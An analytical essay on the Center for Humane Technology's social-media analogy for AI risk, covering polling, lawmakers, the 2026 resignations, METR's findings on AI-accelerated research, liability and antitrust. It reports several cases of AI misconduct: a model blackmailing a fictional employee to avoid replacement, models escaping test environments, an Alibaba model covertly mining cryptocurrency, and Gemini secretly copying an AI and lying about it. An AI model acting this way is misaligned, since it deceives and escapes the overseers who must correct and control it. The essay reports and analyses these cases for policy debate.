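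Critics mostly liked the film, but Weiss-Blatt, who had attacked "The AI Dilemma" three years earlier, did not. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, she accused Roher of false balance for putting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to exterminate humanity. False balance usually means giving a fringe opinion the same weight as settled science. Surveys of AI researchers show that they have not settled the question of extinction, so the charge doesn't fit very well.

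Her complaint that Roher let doubtful statements pass is stronger. In one scene he asks whether anyone had taught an Anthropic model to blackmail a fictional employee, and Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher who also works with CHT, replies that it "learned to do that on its own". Nobody had told the model to blackmail anyone, but Anthropic's researchers had revised the scenario many times and left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. Viewers who don't know this will think the behaviour was far more spontaneous than it was. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) reports that a panel of Dartmouth College professors who discussed the film after a screening also agreed that it amplifies hype.

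Weiss-Blatt argues that the film gradually adopts Harris's point of view. Roher places him between the people who predict doom and those who want to accelerate AI development, and ends with Harris's call to action and a code that sends viewers to a campaign website. She points out that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risks from AI, had given CHT $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups with that concern. This funding is relevant to whether viewers should treat Harris as a neutral guide. She also contrasts his visible emotion about AI and cancer treatment with his statement to Beck that he would not accept a cure for his mother if it meant human extinction. That criticism is less fair, because someone can hope for a cure and still refuse one that would lead to extinction.

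Harris also used the precedent to promote the film. He told TheWrap that if people had understood social media's incentives as clearly in 2013, "we could have chosen something different". His own history makes this doubtful, because his 2013 slides about those incentives spread widely inside Google and the company kept competing for attention. He could reply that employees could not change the incentives but an informed public might have, so the size of the film's audience matters to his argument.

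### What lawmakers took from it

CHT also claims that "The AI Dilemma" introduced concepts such as "the AI race" into mainstream conversation. It cannot have introduced that one. In 2017, newspapers widely reported Vladimir Putin's statement that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and by 2018 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were already warning about talk of an AI race.

The idea that governments should not repeat their mistakes with social media spread further among politicians. On 4 April 2023, less than four weeks after the San Francisco talk, President Joe Biden told his science advisers that social media had already shown what powerful technologies can do without safeguards, and described its harm to young people's mental health.

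The best-known example came on 16 May 2023, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing where Sam Altman testified. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened with an AI imitation of his voice reading words that ChatGPT had written. Blumenthal then said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," and that the results were online predators, toxic content and the exploitation of children. He said Congress now had an obligation to act on AI before the risks became real.

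Blumenthal accepted the core of CHT's argument about entanglement, that lawmakers had waited too long to act on social media and should act early on AI. But he did not apply it to the danger that had most alarmed Harris's contacts in the AI laboratories. He quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant "the effect on jobs", which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, compared the worst case to the atom bomb, not to Facebook.

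Altman told the senators that AI was different from social media and needed a different response, though he called the comparison tempting. He also said that OpenAI did not design its products to maximise engagement. Both answers were convenient for him, but the first was partly right, because few of the harms that Harris and Raskin had listed in March came from ranking posts.

In September 2023 Harris took the argument to the Senate, at a closed meeting that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held with technology executives and their critics. According to press accounts, Harris said that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safeguards from a model Meta had published, and that the model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such information online.

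Lawmakers continued to use the lesson of social media mainly to argue for protecting consumers, especially children. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill's proposal to discourage states from regulating AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had argued that Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy online. That October, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors, and Blumenthal said AI companies were in a "race to the bottom".

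The two senators had also addressed larger dangers a month earlier, when they introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing, including for loss of control. The argument for the bill is based on what such systems might do, and does not depend on what happened with social media.

It is hard to say how much of this came from CHT. Chris Murphy's tweet about chemistry seems to have come from the talk, and CHT says it also briefed governors. But Blumenthal could have drawn the comparison with AI on his own, as many people did that spring. In October 2021 he had chaired the hearing at which Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, presented internal research on the harm Instagram did to teenagers. Agreeing with the comparison also did not make Congress act quickly. Two years after the 2023 AI hearing, Congress had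 passed a law against publishing intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, but no general law on AI.

### What the polls asked

Americans became more concerned about AI around the time CHT made its argument. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. By August 2023 the figure was 52%. Harris and Raskin gave their talk between those surveys, but in the same months people also tried ChatGPT, read about Bing's chatbot and heard leading scientists warn of extinction. The figure then stayed close to 50% for two years, while CHT continued to campaign.

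Later polls show clearly what voters want but give little evidence of why. Fox News polled registered voters twice (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*; Fox News, 2026). The other pollsters had stronger interests in the subject. Toscano and Stone (2026) wrote *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes limits on state AI laws. Blue Rose Research, which advises Democrats, published *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, published *AI Toplines* (2026). Whittaker (2026) reported a poll for Third Way, a centre-left think tank, in *Proceed with Caution*.

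| Source | Date and sample | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Toscano and Stone | Published January 2026; almost 6,200 people in all, including a national sample | Whether AI is "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" or "exciting" | 36%, 35%, 21% and 8% |
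| Blue Rose Research | 22–25 January 2026; 8,559 people | The pace at which AI is advancing | 57% too fast, 26% right, 2% too slow |
| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Whether rules should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first | 80% protection, 19% innovation |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Focus on reviewing advanced models before release, or on helping US companies develop AI quickly | 69% review, 19% speed |
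| Whittaker | July 2026; 1,000 registered voters | How worried people are about a list of problems | The pace of AI in the bottom half, competition with China last |

Voters with very different politics preferred caution to speed in polls run by organizations with very different aims. Fox News's December poll included the usual objection to slowing down, that China would get ahead, and four in five voters still chose caution. That is good news for Harris and Raskin, who had to answer the same objection on stage in 2023.

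The size of such majorities depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on building more powerful AI than already exists. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63% preferred the ban and 17% no regulation. When the other choice was mandatory safety measures, only 21% preferred the ban and 66% the safety measures. The institute also found that 84% agreed with a statement that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. Its pollsters gave no opposing argument, and someone who only wanted Congress to look into the matter would probably have agreed too.

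Voters may also favour caution without thinking much about AI. Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other over the past year. In Whittaker's poll, people worried most about online predators targeting children, and scams against the elderly ranked just behind the rising cost of living. They worried much less about the pace of AI development, which is the concern behind the race argument. But 84% supported safety standards for the most powerful models when pollsters proposed them.

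These worries resemble the ones Blumenthal listed in 2023, and they suggest how the social media precedent could influence voters. Whittaker found that 58% had an unfavourable opinion of social media companies and only 20% a favourable one. Opinion of AI itself was less negative, at 51% unfavourable and 31% favourable. Comparing AI companies with social media companies therefore links them to something most respondents already dislike. Only 7% trusted technology companies to set their own policies on children's safety. These figures don't show whether hearing the comparison changes anyone's opinion, because people with such views might distrust AI companies anyway.

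### Messages tested against one another

Researchers get closer to an answer when they compare messages. Toscano and Stone showed people statements about AI by five public figures without naming the speakers. Of those surveyed, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man and installs "a rich and powerful elite". Fewer agreed with Altman's hopes for scientific progress (38%), a call by the White House adviser David Sacks to clear away red tape (35%), and the investor Marc Andreessen's description of developing AI as a moral obligation (32%).

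Few people oppose moral discernment, so the Pope's statement is easy to agree with, and the ranking partly measures how controversial each statement was. Toscano and Stone measured agreement rather than persuasion, since they did not compare people who had read a statement with people who had not. None of the passages they quote mentions social media.

The researchers ran a randomized experiment on a different question. Each person read about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI and said whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Support for making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. The same survey suggests that voters do not draw a sharp line between consumer harm and catastrophe. In it, 70% favored heavy penalties if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit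 suicide, and 69% favored them if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant.

Blue Rose Research combined experiments on more than 1,000 political videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos that mixed AI with economic populism increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The firm's example warns that AI will destroy most jobs, then promises new jobs and guaranteed health care at the expense of the corporations that profit. The increase in support doesn't show that the videos changed beliefs about AI, since viewers may have responded to the promise of health care.

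In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran the largest experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary rules for AI. They varied three features randomly and independently to measure how much each affected people's choices: whether the rule aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rule was national or international.

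People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a rule if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference appeared in every country, although in China it was too small to rule out chance. CHT campaigns mainly in the United States, so it is unlikely to be why Brazilians and South Africans prefer safety. Their experience of social media could be part of the reason, but Lundgren and Tallberg did not test that.

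A few researchers have studied talk of an AI race. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different messages about an AI arms race with China, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI or cooperate. The messages concerned rivalry between states and did not mention social media companies. None of these polls and experiments isolates the comparison that Harris and Raskin made, so the results are compatible with the comparison having had a large effect on opinion or none at all.

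### September 2026

Far more people encountered the idea of a reckless AI race in one week of September 2026 than had watched "The AI Dilemma" in three years. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post on X drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views.

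*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) asks why Coxon succeeded where better-known people had not. At one point it treats the views as "over 100 million accounts", but X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the same person can be counted several times and many may have scrolled past. The kind of ranking software that Harris blames for spreading outrage may also have helped spread a warning he agrees with.

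One explanation is that people inside Anthropic confirmed Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Two other safety researchers at the company, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. Leike and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, were also insiders, and more senior than Coxon, but Coxon had the support of people who still worked at the company he had left. Their support probably kept the story going, but it can't explain why the post began to spread before they commented.

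Lichtenberg gives more weight to anger about data centres. Several pollsters found that a majority of Americans turned against the centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. In his view, earlier warnings had to succeed on their merits, whereas Coxon addressed people who already resented the industry. The timing fits this explanation. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, just as opinion was turning, and his warning that "the world is in peril" got about a million views.

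But people can be angry about their electricity bills without fearing extinction. Whittaker found in July that data centres were even less popular than AI but ranked in the bottom half of voters' worries. Resentment over data centres may plausibly have made people more willing to believe the worst of AI companies, though nobody has tested this. AI itself had also changed since February. Axios points to large advances in its ability to work alone, hack computers and speed up AI research. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for ways to pace development.

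Lichtenberg's last explanation is a cascade. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran used the term "availability cascade" for a process in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it, which leads more of them to repeat it. A cascade can begin by accident, such as when one popular account shares a post at the right moment, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. This would explain why similar warnings had such different results, but the explanation is very hard to refute because almost any sudden success fits it. With only a handful of resignations to compare, nobody can say how much each cause contributed, and several could easily have combined.

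Neither Axios nor Lichtenberg mentions the social media precedent as a cause. The closest parallel to Harris in the coverage is an aeroplane analogy in Axios, which asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This analogy is more accurate than the one Harris used in 2023 because it places the danger in future machines. CHT may still have made Coxon's warning easier to understand by spending three years talking about a race. *The AI Doc* could not have contributed much to the first wave of attention, since it reached Netflix about a week after Coxon's post.

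Politicians also reacted differently than they had in 2023. Within about two days of a researcher's resignation, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually opposes regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause development. Both were talking about the end of humanity, whereas Blumenthal had interpreted a warning about that risk as a point about jobs. It took the resignation to produce this response, because the lesson of social media had mostly led lawmakers to think of children and consumers.

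All the polls in the table predate Coxon's post, including Third Way's, which was published on 9 September but conducted in July. They therefore can't show how the post affected public opinion. If later polls find more concern, the increase can't be attributed to CHT unless someone separates its influence from Coxon's.

### An experiment that would isolate the comparison

To settle the narrower question of whether the precedent persuades people, researchers could randomly divide a sample into two groups. Both would read the same short account of companies racing to build and release AI. One group would also read that social media companies had competed in a similar way, with harmful results. The other would read an unrelated passage of equal length, so that the groups differed only in whether they saw the comparison. Everyone would then answer the same question.

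If 80% of people already want protection more than innovation, an argument for protection has few people left to persuade. It would be better to ask whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI rules, because voters split 51% to 49% on that question in a May 2026 Fox News poll. Their answers would also show whether they accept the conclusion Harris and Raskin most wanted people to reach, that competitors have to coordinate.

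Suppose the comparison raises support from 50% to 55%. For an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting this, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of supporters in the group that does not read the comparison, and *p*₂ is the share in the group that does. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If *p*₁ is 0.50 and *p*₂ is 0.55, the formula gives about 1,560 people per group, and detecting a smaller difference would take many more.

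| Support without the comparison | Support with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% | 53% | about 4,350 |
| 50% | 52% | about 9,800 |

A third group could read about a different precedent, such as nuclear weapons or aircraft safety. If that passage worked equally well, any vivid example would persuade people as much as social media does. The researchers should also ask separately about harm to children and about loss of control, since lawmakers have used the social media precedent mostly when discussing harm to children. They should question people again a month later, because the effect of a single passage often fades.

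Many participants would already have heard the comparison, or made it themselves, so the experiment would measure the effect of hearing it again. It could not show how "The AI Dilemma" affected people who first watched it in 2023. The basic two-group version would need about 3,120 people, roughly half as many as Toscano and Stone surveyed.

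## Did the comparison point to the wrong danger and the wrong remedy?

Critics can argue in two opposite ways that CHT's comparison of AI to social media misleads people. They can say that Harris and Raskin inflate AI into a catastrophe and draw attention away from the harm it already does. Or they can say that the comparison makes a new danger look like a familiar consumer problem, and so understates the risk that people lose control of AI.

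### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised the first complaint in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute had just published an open letter, signed by Harris and Raskin, asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the letter's speculative dangers distracted from real ones, such as people's reliance on inaccurate tools. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose emergency measures that would confine advanced AI to a few companies and concentrate power.

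Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such talk distracts people from AI's present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 Americans and Britons. Participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms, which remained much greater.

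People can worry about several harms at once, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. The experiments can't rule out that talk of extinction diverts both from other causes. There is little sign of this in CHT's case. Lawmakers mostly used the lesson of social media to argue for protecting children, and CHT helped bring the lawsuits over chatbots. In March 2026 it endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI. The other endorsers include a teachers' union, parents' groups and Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Groups that fear different harms can evidently campaign together, although their endorsements don't show how each group spends its money.

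The comparison is also unlikely to have exaggerated the danger of AI. Harris made AI sound catastrophic by citing a 10% chance of extinction and using the image of a crashing plane. Someone who hears only that AI is a more powerful Instagram will probably imagine something that society has already survived.

### What Harris and Raskin set aside

That is the main point of the second complaint, and "The AI Dilemma" partly supports it. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Raskin set runaway AI aside near the start, and Harris did so again later. Harris said they were talking about a handful of companies pushing new AI into the world as fast as possible, not about bias, lost jobs or the "AGI apocalypse". In line with that concern, they asked for public releases, but not research, to slow down.

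Unlike a feed, which can harm people only after a company releases it, an AI system could escape control while its maker is still training or testing it, and harm people who have never used the product. According to Lichtenberg, the employees of AI companies published their open letter in July 2026 after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a closed test environment. Raskin told Masters of Scale about a model that Alibaba, a Chinese company, was still training. It opened a hidden connection to the outside world and began mining cryptocurrency, and the company discovered this only by accident. Raskin said the model had decided it needed more computing power, which is his interpretation of its behaviour. A rule about public releases would not have prevented either incident.

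Harris and Raskin could reply that they did warn about control. Harris said the best available method of making AI behave, in which people reward good answers and penalise bad ones, was like training a dog with a clicker. He said a nine-year-old trained this way would disobey as soon as the trainer left the room. He also said 30 people were working on making AI more powerful for every one working on safety. Raskin described a model that generated its own training data, kept whatever raised its test scores and repeated the process. He also described one that made a quarter of the programs it was given run 2.5 times faster.

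These examples showed AI beginning to improve AI, but the effects were still small. If all the programs had taken equally long to run, the second model would have cut the total time by 15%. Raskin used both examples to argue that progress would soon become "double exponential". He and Harris had therefore described what could drive a race to develop AI, but they asked companies to slow only the race to deploy it.

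The comparison with social media may not be the reason for this. Harris said that he and Raskin had asked the leading AI safety experts they knew what would help most, and that everyone had told them to slow public deployment selectively. The advice made some sense in early 2023, because the release of ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment and hurried products. Harris and Raskin were also prepared to support more than they proposed in the talk. Less than two weeks later, they signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, which asked for a pause in training.

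### Research behind closed doors

Suppose a company's best model improves by 10 points a year on some scale, and the company releases each model two months after finishing it. The best model available to the public is then less than 2 points behind. If a law makes the company wait a year, the public's model falls 10 points behind, but the company's own still improves by 10 points a year. If the company's models then help its researchers double that rate, the gap grows to 20 points, and outsiders see the acceleration a year late.

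Anthropic has come close to trying what Harris and Raskin proposed. In April 2026 it withheld a new model, Mythos, from the public because the model was so good at hacking. Raskin said the company gave it to 40 other companies so that they could repair their software first, and he called this "a reasonable job". Anthropic could continue its research in the meantime, and two months later it released a model of the same class with safeguards.

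The best evidence on what happens inside such a company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Lorica explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The researchers estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

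Someone who followed only Anthropic's products could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The unreleased models rule out that reading, and including the newest of them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

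According to Lorica, other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to messier work. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This illustrates a race to develop, because a company can lose ground through a published research finding even if no rival product appears.

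Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the training methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

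√(*L* × *C*)

With *C* unchanged, doubling that rate requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Cotra settled on roughly ten, because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12.

The agreement between these two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. If labour counts for two-thirds of the result instead of half, the same calculation gives a factor of about three to five before the adjustment for harder discoveries. People also judge their own speed badly. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. AI has improved greatly since then, but the self-reports still need independent support.

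Even a threefold gain would give a laboratory a strong reason to keep using its best model for research, whether or not it could sell access to the public. A rule that covered only releases would not remove that reason.

### What slower releases can still do

Slower releases would slow development somewhat, because sales help pay for chips. Suppose sales cover 60% of a lab's spending, and a delay reduces those sales by a quarter. The lab's budget would fall by 15% unless investors made up the difference. They might well do so if they expect that the first company that builds self-improving AI will earn a fortune.

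Rivals would also have less to copy. A delay therefore holds back the followers more than the leader, and a leader with a longer lead can afford to be more careful. But copying matters less among the few companies at the front, since each can make its own discoveries.

Delay also has drawbacks. OpenAI has long argued that gradual release lets people find faults and adapt while systems are still fairly weak. The public quickly found the faults in Bing's chatbot and in the flattering version of GPT-4o. If companies waited longer to release their models, outsiders would lose some of these early warnings, and rivals would find it harder to judge one another's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of secrecy makes mutual restraint less likely.

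But an agreement on releases would be easy to check, because anyone can see when a company launches a product. An agreement to slow research would need inspectors or some way to verify how a company uses its chips. Harris and Raskin's original proposal was weaker than a limit on research but much easier to enforce.

### From releases to self-improvement

Harris kept using the language of releases for some time. In September 2023, he spoke to a reporter at the Senate's first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting that Chuck Schumer had called. In Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*, he describes a "race to release" in which each company's new product forces the others to match it. When the reporter asked whether AI threatened humanity, he now openly said yes, but he still attributed the danger to companies releasing products too fast.

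By 2026 the explanation had changed to a race to build AGI, which Harris described in an April interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He moved to it directly from autoplaying videos, which he said each company adopts because it will otherwise lose to one that does. He called this the fundamental problem behind AI as well. Even Anthropic has to keep pace, he argued, or it would lose users, investors and its say in policymaking.

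Raskin went further in his conversation with Masters of Scale, defining the race as a contest to reach recursive self-improvement. He said people in the labs were hardly writing code themselves any more. He admitted he used to roll his eyes when researchers talked about AI systems colluding against people. He took the idea seriously after an experiment in which Google's Gemini, asked to clean up a computer's files, secretly copied a smaller AI to another machine and lied about it.

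In September 2026 Harris cited the laboratories' own staff in support of slowing work on the most capable AI systems. ChinaTechNews' *Former Google employee & nonprofit co-founder adds to growing calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that 1,300 of them had signed a letter supporting a slowdown, but the letter is worded more cautiously than he suggested.

Harris and Raskin kept their theory of competition but corrected the part of their first diagnosis that mattered most for policy. Harris's April interview supports the view that they only extended that diagnosis. They still hold that a company that holds back alone will lose, and their third rule of technology never specified what the companies were racing to do. But if they had only extended the diagnosis, their old advice would still be sound. In 2023 Harris told companies that they could continue their research as fast as possible, and he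 now wants them to slow that research.

They had good reasons to change their minds. In early 2023 the risk from AI that improves AI was mostly a forecast, but by 2026 METR could measure some of it. Still, researchers had published that forecast long before the talk, and Raskin described it on stage. A listener who remembered only the comparison with social media would have expected the danger to come from using a phone.

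### Acting before entanglement

The first remedy Harris and Raskin took from social media was to act before society came to depend on the technology. But to avoid losing control of AI, governments would need to act before it takes over most AI research, which could happen while most people still use chatbots only to write emails.

The argument for early action is stronger for the risk of losing control of AI than it was for social media. Courts forced changes on Meta late, but those changes were still useful. By definition, people could not correct an AI system after losing control of it, so they could not learn from the failure and then write better rules.

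Collingridge's problem remains, because early regulators have to guess. They could reduce the guesswork by agreeing in advance on a measurable threshold that triggers stricter rules. Anthropic's safety policy includes such a threshold. According to Cotra, the company meets it when AI's contribution makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, or when the company expects this to happen. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models.

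In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This shows how easily outsiders can learn too late that a threshold has been crossed. Such a threshold is of limited use to a government as a trigger for action if only the company can see when its models cross it.

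Harris warned in 2023 that social media became hard to regulate once politics and economic growth depended on it. AI can become hard to regulate for the same reason, even if no user becomes attached to a chatbot. This kind of entanglement has already begun. Raskin told Masters of Scale that AI companies had put $190 million into the 2026 midterm elections.

### Making developers pay

At the end of the talk, Raskin passed on two further proposals from other people. One would require a company to know who its customers are before giving them a new model, and the other would make the company liable for what its models do. He compared this liability to having to pay when your child breaks something in a supermarket.

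CHT developed the second idea in its *Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* (2024), which would treat AI systems as products and hold their developers responsible for harm under product liability law. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case similarly treated Character.AI's app as a product for claims about its design. That September, senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let injured people and attorneys general sue AI developers over defective designs.

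Legal liability is well suited to a race because it doesn't require rivals to agree. Every company faces the same rule, even if its executives dismiss the danger. Liability also gives each company a financial reason to consider the harm it does to others, as a fine would in the example of two social media platforms. The settlements over teenage addiction suggest that liability can work on large companies, though slowly.

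Liability works much less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth and because courts might not be functioning after the worst ones. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $10 billion, or 2% of that. The company has almost no financial reason to avoid the other 98% of the expected damage.

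Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have turned into disasters. If the company in the example could expect ten such accidents before a catastrophe, courts would need to add $49 billion to the damages in each to cover the missing $490 billion. But the method fails if no smaller accidents precede the catastrophe, and judges would have to estimate probabilities that experts disagree about enormously.

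Product liability also depends on someone having supplied a product. If a model escapes from a laboratory before release, the victims would need a different legal theory, such as negligence or the strict liability that applies to blasting with explosives. Weil favours extending that strict liability to the training of advanced AI by treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity. A California law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, places a modest duty on the largest developers that also covers unreleased models. They must send state officials summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

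### An agreement among rivals

Harris and Raskin's main remedy was always a negotiated agreement, and Raskin now complains that nobody has really tried to reach one. On Masters of Scale, he asked why delegates from 100 countries had not spent six weeks locked in a hotel until they produced one. Bretton Woods offers a precedent. Delegates from 44 countries spent three weeks in a hotel there in 1944, although they were designing a financial system rather than restraining one another's research.

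Many people inside the laboratories share the reasoning. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,171 employee signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that competitive pressure stops each company and country from slowing down alone. This is close to Raskin's third rule, but the letter does not mention social media and bases its case on what the signers expected from AI research.

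The letter's signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so a person could reasonably sign the letter and still oppose a slowdown now. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the request in similar terms. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) instead described it as a demand for slower development, as Harris did in September. Some signers do want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that the world must "coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote only of a possible need for coordination and wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

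On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California. They argued that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow their progress, and that paying customers would get less for their money. They cited the July letter as early evidence of coordination.

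According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals replace individual accountability with collective restraint. They do not object if a company slows down on its own or if the companies ask the government for regulation. Their lead lawyer said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies determined its safety, so he shares CHT's fear but thinks its remedy would make things worse.

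Two antitrust cases give him some support. In 1969 four American carmakers settled a government suit alleging that they had agreed to delay the development of pollution controls. Companies allowed to agree to slow a dangerous technology could also agree to slow an expensive safeguard. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. It held that competitors cannot justify an agreement to limit competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and CHT makes very nearly that claim about AI.

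The suit still faces an obstacle, because four executives who publicly endorse the same goal have not necessarily made an agreement. None of them appears to have promised a particular pace. METR found that in October Anthropic was still improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. The statements were not binding, though they may have changed what each company believed about its rivals.

Amodei foresaw the legal problem and wrote that the government should mediate talks between the laboratories "or at least enable" them. A narrow permission to hold such talks, with officials present and the agreement published, would answer much of the plaintiffs' objection. The agreement would not bind Chinese companies, so it could gain only as much time as the American lead allows.

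A company can also pause without any agreement. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. This fits the example of two laboratories, in which a company becomes careful once it expects a disaster to hurt it enough. It also counts against the claim that no company can stop alone, although pausing to repair a fault is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

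### Other lessons from the same history

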